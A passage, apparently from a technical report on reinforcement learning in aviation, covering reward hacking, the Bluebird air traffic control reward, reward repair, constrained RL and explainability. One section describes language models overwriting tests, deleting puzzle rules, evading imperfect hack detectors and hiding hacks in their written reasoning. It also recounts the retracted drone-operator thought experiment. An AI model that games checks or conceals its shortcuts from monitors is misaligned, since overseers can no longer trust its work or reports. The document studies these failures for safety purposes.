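Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other, and they write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their proofs also assume a finite number of states. The theorem mainly means that developers seeking approval cannot normally show that a reward is safe by arguing that it is a simplified version of the true one, so they need evidence about the policy that training produced.

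*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less demanding definition of reward hacking. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In air traffic control, the obvious base policy is how controllers work now, so the test would be whether the agent does worse than they do, though someone would still have to judge what counts as worse.

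### Flawed rewards and flawed simulators

Unintended behaviour can also come from the training environment, even if the reward formula is sound. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 cases from evolutionary computation, a method that generates many candidate solutions, keeps and recombines those with the highest scores, and repeats. The score has the same function as a reward in RL.

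Two experiments by Karl Sims with simulated creatures show that unintended behaviour can come from a fault in the score or in the simulator. In one, he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they grew tall and fell over. Falling is a fast way to cover a short distance, so the fault was in the score. In the other, creatures that were supposed to swim twitched small parts of their bodies so quickly that errors built up in the simulator's approximate, step-by-step calculation of motion and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Speed was a reasonable measure of swimming, but the simulator allowed movement that would be impossible for a real creature.

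The aviation case of a flawed simulator concerns equipment that stops an aircraft on a runway. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and a computer adjusts the brake pressure on the drums as the cable runs out. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved programs to set that pressure. The requirements were unusually clear:

- stop the aircraft as close as possible to a target distance, and always within 335 metres;
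- keep the force on the cable below 360 kilonewtons;
- keep the deceleration of the pilot below 2.8 g;
- keep the force on the hook below the structural limit of the aircraft.

A simulator ran each program and added penalty points for failing any of the written requirements, so a perfect program would score zero. The penalties followed those requirements about as closely as any reward could.

According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, programs that seemed nearly perfect appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force so large that the number overflowed the memory reserved for it and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated that there was no force on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and gave a perfect score. *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) gives a slightly different account, in which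 the programs returned "not a number", the special value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and the simulator mishandled it. In both accounts, a numerical fault in the simulator gave a useless program a top score. Soon every program in the population exploited the fault.

Feldt repaired the simulator, checked it for similar faults and restarted the experiment. Of the 80 programs in the published study, the best failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings and the worst on 3,609. Feldt warned in his 1998 paper that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, because every program is evaluated in it, making it a "single point of failure".

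The remedy depends on whether the reward or the simulator is flawed. Behaviour that exploits a flawed reward would work equally well on a real runway and be equally unwelcome there, so designers have to change the reward. If the behaviour instead relies on a simulator flaw, it would fail on a real runway, and rewording the reward would not reveal why. The definition by Skalse and colleagues applies directly only to flawed rewards, since it compares both returns in the same environment. In *AI Finds A Way*, a newer collection of 26 cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between gaming the training signal and breaking the intended constraints of the environment. They report that both failures persist with modern generative models.

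The best-known aviation example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. According to the organisers' summary, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, training had reinforced the drone for destroying missile sites while a human kept the final decision, and the drone killed the operator for forbidding some of the strikes. The Air Force denied running any such test. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* reports that Hamilton retracted the account and that the Royal Aeronautical Society, the conference organiser, said he had described a hypothetical "thought experiment". In his correction, reprinted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), Hamilton said "We've never run that experiment"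 but maintained that the outcome was plausible. The story illustrates a reward with a missing penalty, but it is not evidence that any system has behaved this way.

### The reward of an air traffic control agent

Project Bluebird provides a real example of a reward function. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to guide two simulated Boeing 757s through a fictional sector at 30,000 feet. A run lasts up to 300 six-second steps, or half an hour. At each step the agent can turn one of the aircraft ten degrees left or right, or do nothing.

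The reward has four parts. In the table, distances are in nautical miles.

| Part of the reward | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on the route | exp(−(d ÷ 6)²) − 1, where d is the distance from the centreline | 1.0 |
| Limiting instructions | n ÷ 10 − 1 while n is below 10, then 0, where n is the number of steps since the last instruction | 0.25, or 0.3 when the agent must also keep the aircraft apart |
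| Keeping aircraft apart | (D ÷ 150 − 1) × exp(−(m ÷ 5)²) while D is below 150, where D is the present distance between the aircraft and m is the smallest distance predicted | 2.0, used only when the agent must keep the aircraft apart |
| Bonus at the end | 5 points for each of three goals, and 20 more for meeting all three | 1.0 |

The first three parts are never positive, so the agent does best by keeping them close to zero. The three goals at the end are to reach the exit at the correct level, stay inside the sector, and use fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft.

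Carvell and colleagues first trained an agent with no penalty or bonus to limit how many instructions it issued. It issued an average of 113 per run over 100 test runs, often turning an aircraft left and then right again to keep it near the centreline. Nothing in its reward discouraged this. A controller would find this behaviour unacceptable, because every instruction takes up radio time and the pilot's attention. With the penalty, the average fell to 14.5.

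The agent now left an aircraft alone for long stretches and then issued several turns in a row. One turn near the middle of the sector consisted of seven separate instructions to turn right ten degrees. The formula explains this behaviour because it penalises instructions less when they come close together. If n starts from zero at each instruction, an isolated instruction incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 = 5.5 points before weighting. A second instruction much later adds another 5.5, for a total of 11. A second instruction on the next step cuts the first series short after one point, so the total is 1 + 5.5 = 6.5.

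| Number of instructions | Cost if far apart | Cost if in succession |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 38.5 | 11.5 |

These illustrative sums leave out discounting and the other parts of the reward, but they show that once the agent has issued one instruction, each further one reduces the reward by only one point if it follows immediately. A penalty meant to space out instructions therefore also lets the agent bunch them together with little loss of reward.

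Carvell and colleagues used this in a technique called action stacking, which is applied after training. When the policy selects a turn, the program updates the aircraft's assigned heading, keeps its position fixed and runs the policy again, until the policy selects no action or an action for the other aircraft. The program then adds up the identical turns and issues them as a single clearance, so the seven small turns become "turn right 70 degrees". Stacking reduced the average to 7.2 instructions per run. An agent trained to choose among 37 actions, including large turns, averaged 6.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

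Stacking corrects the form of the instructions without changing the reward that produced them. It also presents the policy with slightly unfamiliar states, because in training an aircraft flew for six seconds between turns. The results suggest that this did little harm in simple navigation.

Keeping the aircraft apart was harder. After more than 30 million steps of training, the stacked agent lost separation in one of 100 runs, and the agent with 37 actions did so in nine. The stacked agent also issued an average of 81.2 instructions per run, although its bonus required fewer than 30 per aircraft, or 60 in all. Discounting may be part of the reason. The bonus is worth 25 points, but with γ at 0.99, 25 points at the end of a 300-step run are worth about 1.2 at the beginning. A penalty of 0.1 on every step adds up to about 9.5 after the same discounting. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback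 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) attributes many cases of reward hacking to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up.

### Safety trade-offs hidden in the weights

The weights place a detour and a dangerous pass on one scale. Suppose two aircraft are 30 miles apart and the simulator predicts that they will pass 4 miles apart, less than the required 5. The weighted cost for that step is

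2 × (1 − 30 ÷ 150) × exp(−(4 ÷ 5)²) = 0.84.

An aircraft 8.2 miles from its centreline incurs the same cost. At 10 miles, where the sector ends, the cost is 0.94. On that step, the reward function penalises an aircraft at the edge of the sector slightly more than it penalises two aircraft on course for a loss of separation.

A second illustration shows how much depends on the choice of weight. Two aircraft fly towards each other along the same route, again 30 miles apart, and only one of them moves aside, onto a parallel track. The further it moves, the more it pays for leaving the route and the less it pays for the predicted pass. One can calculate the distance at which the two costs together are lowest:

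| Weight on keeping aircraft apart | Cheapest passing distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 miles |
| 1.5 | 6.7 miles |
| 2 (the weight used) | 8.3 miles |
| 3 | 10.1 miles |

With a weight of 1, allowing a loss of separation would give the highest reward at that moment. This calculation covers a single step, but a trained agent takes account of the whole run, so the Bluebird agent may behave differently. In one published example, the agent moved both aircraft, and they passed 18 miles apart.

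Carvell and colleagues chose the weights by trying various combinations and checking them against the three goals that earn the bonus, none of which measures separation. An auditor could not trace the figure of 2.0 to any requirement, even though it helps determine how close the aircraft come. A weighted sum allows a straighter route to compensate for a closer pass, which a written minimum of 5 miles does not allow.

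### Penalising a loss of separation only when it occurs

The Bluebird reward does at least penalise dangerous situations before aircraft lose separation. Carvell and colleagues criticise an otherwise realistic earlier RL system by Vouros and colleagues because its reward penalised only actual losses of separation. They want a reward to encourage fail-safe control, a standard that both candidates in Machine Basic Training failed to meet.

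Carvell and colleagues argue that a reward penalising only losses of separation allows many solutions that controllers would judge extremely unsafe. Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on at the same level, each flying 8 miles a minute. One agent turns them when they are 100 miles apart, and another waits until they are 32 miles apart, two minutes before they would meet. If both turns succeed, the reward scores the two agents equally on safety. But if a pilot misses the late instruction and the controller has to repeat it 30 seconds later, the aircraft are 8 miles closer by then.

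The Bluebird formula penalises the head-on course once the aircraft are within 150 miles of each other. The longer they stay on that course, the larger the weighted penalty per step, which rises from 0.67 at 100 miles to 1.57 at 32 miles. The prediction is still a proxy for a controller's judgement. A predicted pass of 8 miles incurs almost no penalty, whether the wind is steady or changing and whether the pilots respond quickly or slowly.

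### More capable agents

A small agent may behave well only because it has not found the flaw in its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by building nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: road traffic, a response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew.

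| Flaw in the proxy | Example from road traffic | Cases in which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| The right goals with the wrong weights | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| A different quantity in place of the goal | average speed in place of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| The right quantity measured in too small an area | speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The true goal included short journeys, but the proxy reward used the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

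When average speed is the proxy, a car can improve it by not merging. In an invented example, one car joins ten others and all eleven then travel at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If the car instead stays stationary on the slip road and the other ten travel at 30, the average across all eleven rises to 27.3, even though the stationary car never reaches its destination.

The insulin task used a simulator, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, of patients with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the agent received the patient's glucose readings and insulin doses from the past four hours and chose the next dose. The proxy reward measured the medical risk from unhealthy glucose levels. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient with little money, counting $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Larger networks reduced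 the risk further but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

This case is less clear than the traffic one. At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and many doctors would accept that insulin cost to avoid a dangerous episode. Whether the agent misbehaved depends on whose objective is the true one, and the reward's designers must decide this before any test can detect reward hacking.

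Factors other than network size also reduced the true reward. In the Atari game, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In the COVID-19 task, more accurate information about infections slightly reduced the true reward.

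In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Results from smaller networks gave little warning of this drop. The true reward and the reward used in training were strongly and positively correlated in most tasks, even where reward hacking occurred, so a designer who checked that higher scores usually came with better outcomes would have found nothing wrong.

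Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, smaller network. They measured how often a detector rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. The best result was 89%, on a traffic bottleneck, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

These experiments used small networks in simulators, with flaws that the researchers built in deliberately, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real projects go wrong. They still show that evidence about one agent may not apply to a more capable agent trained on the same reward. Carvell and colleagues plan to extend their agent to control climbs and descents together with turns. Its behaviour with two aircraft at a single level will be weak evidence of how the extended version will behave, even if the existing reward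 terms stay the same.

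## Methods for repairing, learning and constraining rewards

When an agent misbehaves, its designers usually edit the reward by hand, retrain the agent and check its behavior again. Several methods replace part of this cycle with a calculation. Depending on the method, people have to supply a rough measure of progress, comparisons between recorded runs, or a limit on harm.

### Potential-based shaping

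An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a task learns slowly, because its early, nearly random attempts rarely get that far. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called shaping. Careless shaping can change what the agent learns. Suppose an aircraft earns one point for every mile it moves closer to the sector exit and loses nothing for moving away. It can fly ten miles towards the exit, fly back and repeat, earning ten points on every loop without leaving the sector.

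Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the exit in miles. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's usual discount factor. With γ at 1 for simplicity, flying from 50 miles out to 40 adds −40 + 50 = 10 points. Flying back subtracts 10, so the loop earns nothing.

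The additional rewards over a whole run add up to very little. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the run started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

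Shaping speeds up learning by giving the agent useful feedback from its first step. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped agent learns exactly as an unshaped one would if its initial estimates of each action's value already included the potential. The potential therefore acts as a starting estimate, so a good one reduces the exploration needed, and an agent given a poor one can still catch up with further training.

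The guarantee also means that shaping cannot correct a wrong objective, since the best policy is still the one that was best under the original reward. In the earlier illustration of the Bluebird reward, a weight of 1 on keeping aircraft apart made a pass at 3.4 miles the best-scoring option, so shaping would only help an agent find that loss of separation sooner.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

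Instructors can recognise a good clearance without being able to write a formula for one. In preference learning, a person uses this ability to choose the better of two recorded runs. According to experiments cited in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023), people find such relative judgements easier than absolute scores and make them more consistently.

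The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, connects the choice to an unknown reward function:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))

R(τ) is the total reward of a run. If two runs have equal totals, the person is equally likely to choose either. The person chooses a run that is two points better 88% of the time, and one that is five points better 99% of the time. A training algorithm adjusts a reward model, usually a neural network, until the model assigns high probability to the choices people made. An RL agent then trains on the reward model, and its new runs provide more pairs for people to compare.

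Because the comparisons concern whole runs, they do not directly show which step made a run worse. If late turns and untidy exits always occur together in the recordings, the model may learn to penalise either one. People also make mistakes and disagree with one another, as the Bluebird instructors did. The learned reward is still a proxy, and it is least reliable for behaviour unlike anything in the recordings. An agent optimising for a higher score may well find such behaviour.

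### Reward trees for fast-jet handling

A neural reward model also makes it harder to trace the agent's objective, since a list of terms and weights gives way to thousands of numbers. In 2023 Bewley and colleagues tried to avoid this by learning the reward as a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to a score. They wanted to capture how skilled pilots handle a fast jet, and they used three simulated tasks:

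- **Follow:** turn onto the path of an aircraft flying the opposite way, and stay on it.
- **Chase:** pursue an aircraft that moves erratically, without dropping below a safe altitude.
- **Land:** make a safe approach to a runway from a random starting position.

No pilots took part. For each task the researchers wrote a formula to serve as the expert's hidden judgement, and a program used it to choose the better of two runs. In Chase, each step scored

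−(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × |roll| + 100 if the altitude was below 50).

The learning algorithm did not see this formula. It saw which run won each comparison, and 30 measurements for each step, such as distance, roll and thrust. From these it built a tree in four stages:

1. It estimated a total score for every run, so that runs that won their comparisons scored higher.
2. It divided each run's score equally among its steps.
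3. It sorted the steps into groups by adding questions, such as whether the altitude was below 50, and gave each group the average score of its steps. At each point it chose the question that most reduced the number of wrongly predicted comparisons.
4. It removed questions that contributed too little to justify a larger tree.

The finished trees had about 20 groups. An auditor can trace any score through a few questions to its group, and then to the recorded runs that determined it.

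The agent flew 200 runs while the program made up to 1,000 comparisons, and the algorithm rebuilt the tree after every run. The table gives the median loss of performance over ten repeats. A loss of 0 means the agent did as well as one given the hidden formula, and a loss of 1 means it did no better than an agent acting at random.

| Task | Neural reward | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
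| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Readable rules reduced performance by 4 to 12 percentage points. With both kinds of reward, performance did not drop significantly until more than about 20% of the comparisons contained errors.

In Follow and Land, the trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the neural networks did, yet the agents trained on them performed worse, so a developer cannot judge a learned reward by its accuracy on comparisons alone. The best tree for Chase had clearly learned the altitude rule, but its agent still broke the rule in 8 of 500 runs. At about 20 seconds per run, that is eight violations in less than three hours of simulated flying. A readable reward also does not make the agent readable, because the agent here chose its actions by planning with five neural networks that predicted how the aircraft would move.

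### Repairing a written reward

Designers often have a formula that is mostly right, and learning from comparisons alone throws it away. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the formula and learn a correction g to add to it:

r_repaired = r_written + g

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also needs a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of what people do now. Each round has four steps:

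1. Train an agent on the current version of the reward.
2. Record runs by this agent and by the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the comparisons collected so far.

The fitting step favours small, downward corrections. If the written reward ranks a pair correctly, the algorithm keeps g near zero for both runs. If the reward ranks the pair wrongly, the algorithm keeps g near zero for the better run, so most of the correction lowers the score of the worse one. The researchers reason that reward hacking usually arises where a formula gives bad behaviour too much credit. This preference for downward corrections fades over successive rounds, in case the formula instead gives good behaviour too little credit.

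An invented example, adapted from two abstract cases that the researchers analyse, shows how a repair can succeed or stall. Suppose the written reward gives four manoeuvres these scores:

| Manoeuvre | Written score |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 8 |
| C (the reference policy's choice) | 5 |
| D | 4 |

The agent starts with manoeuvre A. A person prefers C to A, so the correction lowers A's score below 5 and the agent switches to B. If B is the best manoeuvre, a single comparison has repaired the reward. But if D is the best, the agent never tries it, because the person compares B with C and prefers B, as the reward already predicts, so the scores don't change.

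Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated road traffic, COVID-19 and insulin tasks like those of Pan and colleagues, and on a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. In the insulin task, they made the patient's health the true goal and the cost of treatment the flawed proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' setup.

The experiments tested the method against four other ways of learning or correcting a reward from comparisons, running each nine times per task. In every task except traffic, the method did significantly better than each of the others in at least one round. None of the others did significantly better than it in any task once the comparisons had begun. The repaired agents also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. A reference policy with random initial weights worked almost as well as a realistic one.

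As in the fast-jet experiments, a program made all the comparisons, using the true reward with random errors added. In the grid world, performance fell when the researchers doubled the randomness of the comparisons, so that one previously right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time. The method also failed there when it started from a meaningless reward. In the insulin task, a new agent trained on the repaired reward did well at first, but its true performance declined when training continued far beyond the length used during the repair. A developer who retrains an agent for longer would therefore need to check the reward again.

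The researchers proved that, once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee would be valuable if the reference were controllers' current practice. But the proof assumes error-free comparisons between every possible run of the agent and every possible run of the reference policy, and instructors who often disagree about a single run cannot supply these.

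### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires no comparisons. It starts from the fact that designers write a reward with a particular training environment in mind. The formula is good evidence of what they want in that environment and weak evidence of what they want elsewhere. Bayes' rule expresses this:

P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) × P(w)

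Here v is the written reward and w is a possible true reward. P(w) is how plausible w seemed beforehand. P(v | w) is the chance that a competent designer who wanted w would have written v. This chance is higher when the behaviour that v produces in the training environment scores better under w.

Suppose a simulator has two routes to a runway, a 10-minute route over a town and a 12-minute route around it. The designer can set the penalty for flying over the town to equal either 1 or 5 minutes of delay. The designer chooses 5, so the agent flies around the town.

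- If the true cost is 5, flying over the town costs 15 in total and flying around costs 12. The designer's choice produces the better behaviour by 3 points, and a standard exponential formula gives a 95% chance that a designer would make it.
- If the true cost is 1, the totals are 11 and 12. The choice produces the worse behaviour by 1 point, and the chance falls to 27%.

Starting from even odds, the probability that the true cost is 5 becomes 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.27), or 78%.

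Suppose the designer wrote no penalty for thunderstorms, and the simulator contained no storms. Any storm penalty would have produced the same behaviour in the simulator, so its absence is no evidence that storms are harmless. If the true penalty for crossing a storm was equally likely to be 0 or 50 before the agent saw the written reward, it still is. An agent that took the written reward literally would cross a storm to save four minutes, while one that used the inferred odds would expect a penalty of 25 and go around.

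The method protects against a missing penalty only if somebody has listed the hazard, in this case storms, as possibly relevant and given a plausible range of penalties for it. The calculation is also demanding, because it requires finding the agent's best behaviour under many candidate rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the method assumes the written reward already produces nearly optimal behaviour in the environment it was written for, which was not true in any of their own test tasks.

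### Limits on cost

With all these methods, the agent still maximises a single total, so enough of one benefit can outweigh a danger. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Young, 2024) gives an aviation example. The researchers, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA, trained agents to decide when a simulated electric air taxi should divert, for example because its battery was low. An aircraft earned 1 point for reaching its destination and 0.5 for reaching an alternative landing site, and lost 2 points if it ran out of energy.

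Suppose an aircraft that continues to its destination has a probability p of running out of energy, while the alternative site is certain to be within reach. Leaving out the smaller terms and an additional penalty for endangering people on the ground, continuing is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 2 = 1 − 3p.

This is more than 0.5 whenever p is below one in six, so the main terms of the reward favour continuing even at a 15% risk of running out of energy. A designer who wanted the aircraft to divert at any risk above one in a thousand would have to raise the penalty from 2 to 499. The trained agents may have been more cautious than this calculation implies, because the reward's other terms also influenced them.

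Constrained RL sets a limit on the danger instead of a price. It keeps the reward R for useful work and adds a separate cost C for harm, then looks for the policy that will

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J_R is the average return, J_C is the average total cost, and d is the limit. If the cost is 1 for running out of energy and 0 otherwise, J_C is the probability of running out on a flight. The algorithm combines the two through a multiplier λ (lambda):

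J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

It improves the policy for the current value of λ and then measures the average cost. It raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers λ, but never below zero, if the cost is below the limit. Ideally, λ settles at a value just high enough to keep the cost within the limit, so no designer has to guess it. The limit can come from a safety assessment, so an auditor could trace it to a requirement, unlike the weights in the Bluebird reward.

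But a limit on average cost may permit rare disasters. In an invented example, a slight deviation from the route has a cost of 0.1 and a collision has a cost of 100.

| Policy | Average cost per flight | Average over the worst 1% of flights |
|---|---|---|
| A: costs 0.1 on every flight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B: costs 100 on one flight in 1,000 and nothing on the rest | 0.1 | 10 |
| C: costs 100 on one flight in 100,000 and nothing on the rest | 0.001 | 0.1 |

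All three policies satisfy a limit of 0.1 on the average cost, although one of them causes a collision every thousand flights. The average also depends on the mix of conditions in the simulator. If 1% of simulated flights are in fog and the agent fails on 10% of those and no others, its overall failure rate is 0.1%. In a week of continuous fog, it would be 10%.

Risk-sensitive RL limits bad outcomes directly. One common measure is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of runs, as in the last column of the table. A limit of 1 on that measure rules out policy B. Another option is to limit the probability that the cost of a run exceeds a given level, which resembles how the FAA states its failure limits.

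Policy C still passes the test on the worst 1% of flights, because its collisions are rare even among those. A designer could look at the worst flight in 100,000 instead, but the algorithm would then need millions of simulated flights to produce a few dozen collisions. For catastrophic failures in aviation, which must be far rarer, training cannot provide enough examples. The multiplier also responds only after a policy has exceeded the limit, so the agent violates the limit while it learns. Designers who need to rule out an action can use a shield, a separate mechanism that blocks it.

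### Penalising each fault as it appears

Most development teams take the simpler approach of looking for bad behaviour, adding a penalty for it and training again. Alvarez and colleagues extended the reward for their air taxis in response to behaviour they had observed or expected, then tuned the numbers by hand, one at a time. One term penalises an aircraft for returning to its departure point when it could have flown safely to its destination.

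The best agent brought 95.2% of aircraft to a landing site, compared with 76.1% for a program of hand-written rules and 46.2% for aircraft with neither. Adding to the reward had side effects. After the researchers introduced areas where aircraft could lose control, the agent learned to avoid them, but lost some of that ability as it got better at saving energy. The team had to store millions of earlier simulation steps so the agent could keep practising on them. Some of the final flight paths still had unexpected features that might make them unsuitable for real operations.

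A penalty works only on faults that somebody can detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues used language models to test what happens to undetected faults. In one small task, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer and, because of a deliberate flaw in the reward, another 0.1 for using an emphatic word. A detector recognised "actually" but missed "indeed". The last column below assumes a penalty of 0.5 for each detection.

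| Answer | Reward without a penalty | Reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The penalty removes only one of the two highest-reward answers, so the model learns to write the other, "indeed", and a larger penalty would not change this.

The same thing happened in a harder task. An 8-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and return its solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The detector recognised only replaced tests. Without any penalty, the model replaced the test in most attempts. The penalty stopped this, but the model deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before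 RL began. The penalty reduced cheating overall, but a developer who relied on the detector would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related effect in a small training run, where a penalty on shortcuts also changed the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how often the model hacked, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

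The kind of errors a detector makes can matter more than their number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a smaller language model on programming problems in which it could overwrite the tests. When they penalised hacks detected by another language model or by a probe of the model's internal activity, most training runs still ended in hacking. Artificial detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, but made their errors at random, did as well or better, because random errors leave the model no pattern to exploit. With the 90% detector, hacking earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25.

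Ward and colleagues propose using the detector without changing the reward. They add two sets of artificial neurons to the model. Training on flagged attempts changes only one set, while training on all other attempts changes both. After training, they delete the set that learned from the flagged attempts. In the puzzle task, this reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, including the kinds the detector missed, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before RL. When they deleted the same set after training without this separation, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

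The percentages from these experiments do not apply to control policies. Ward and colleagues gave their puzzle model examples of cheating before RL, whereas a policy that steers aircraft has to discover a flaw by trial and error. Google's result concerns written reasoning, which a small network that outputs headings does not produce. A simulator can measure the distance between two aircraft exactly, so an agent cannot hide a loss of separation the way a language model can hide a hack.

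The underlying mechanism does carry over, because it requires only two behaviours that earn a high reward, and a penalty that covers only one of them. The Bluebird agent's bunched instructions are a mild example. The risk will grow if developers train agents on less exact measures. A reward learned from assessors' comments, for instance, would probably have systematic errors that an agent could learn to exploit. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors and assessors out of training and using them only to test the finished policy.

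## Explaining the decisions of a learned system

People need explanations of a learned component's output at different times and for different purposes. A controller who receives a suggested turn has seconds to accept or reject it. An engineer can study the same suggestion for days during development, and an investigator may examine it after an accident.

### Operational and development explainability

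EASA's concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an application reaches its results. It distinguishes operational explainability, for people who work with the machine learning component, from development and post-operations explainability, for those who build, approve, maintain or investigate it.

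| Person | When | What an explanation should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or controller | during operation, often within seconds | judging whether this output is appropriate now |
| Engineer | during development | finding errors, biases and conditions of poor performance |
| Certifier | before approval and during oversight | linking inputs to outputs and looking for unintended behaviour |
| Safety investigator | after an accident or incident | reconstructing what the component did and why |

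EASA considers that a display that only highlights nearby traffic needs no special explanation, because it does not change how the crew works. Explanation becomes necessary when a system suggests a decision, such as where to divert. The crew should receive the explanation before any action that affects the rest of the flight, such as lowering the landing gear. In an emergency, the explanation may have to wait until afterwards, because nobody has time to read it. Users can also learn in training how a system generally behaves, which EASA calls latent explainability.

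Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about a hypothetical trial in London airspace, shows how controllers, engineers and regulators need different explanations. The controller wants to know why the agent suggested a particular clearance for a particular aircraft, why it did so at that moment, and why the turn was so large. The engineer wants to know which parts of the reward dominated and where the policy was uncertain. The regulator wants evidence that relates the agent's behaviour to the standards for human controllers.

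Investigators who have the recorded inputs and the frozen weights can usually reproduce a network's output, but the replay doesn't show why the network produced it. In Tempe, the NTSB could trace the error because the software passed named labels from one stage to the next. A single network that turns traffic data into headings has no such stages, so investigators could not trace an error in the same way.

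EASA also expects developers to ensure that each explanation is valid. Its concept paper suggests ways to meet the objectives on content, detail and timing, but none for validity. Researchers usually call this property faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the output, and it can sound convincing without being faithful.

### Splitting an action's value by reward term

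This hypothetical conflict between two aircraft illustrates the main methods. Aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north at the same altitude, both at 8 miles a minute. A is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 44 miles away. If neither turns, they will pass 2.8 miles apart in a little over five minutes. An RL agent turns B ten degrees left, so it passes behind A and the gap increases to about 8 miles.

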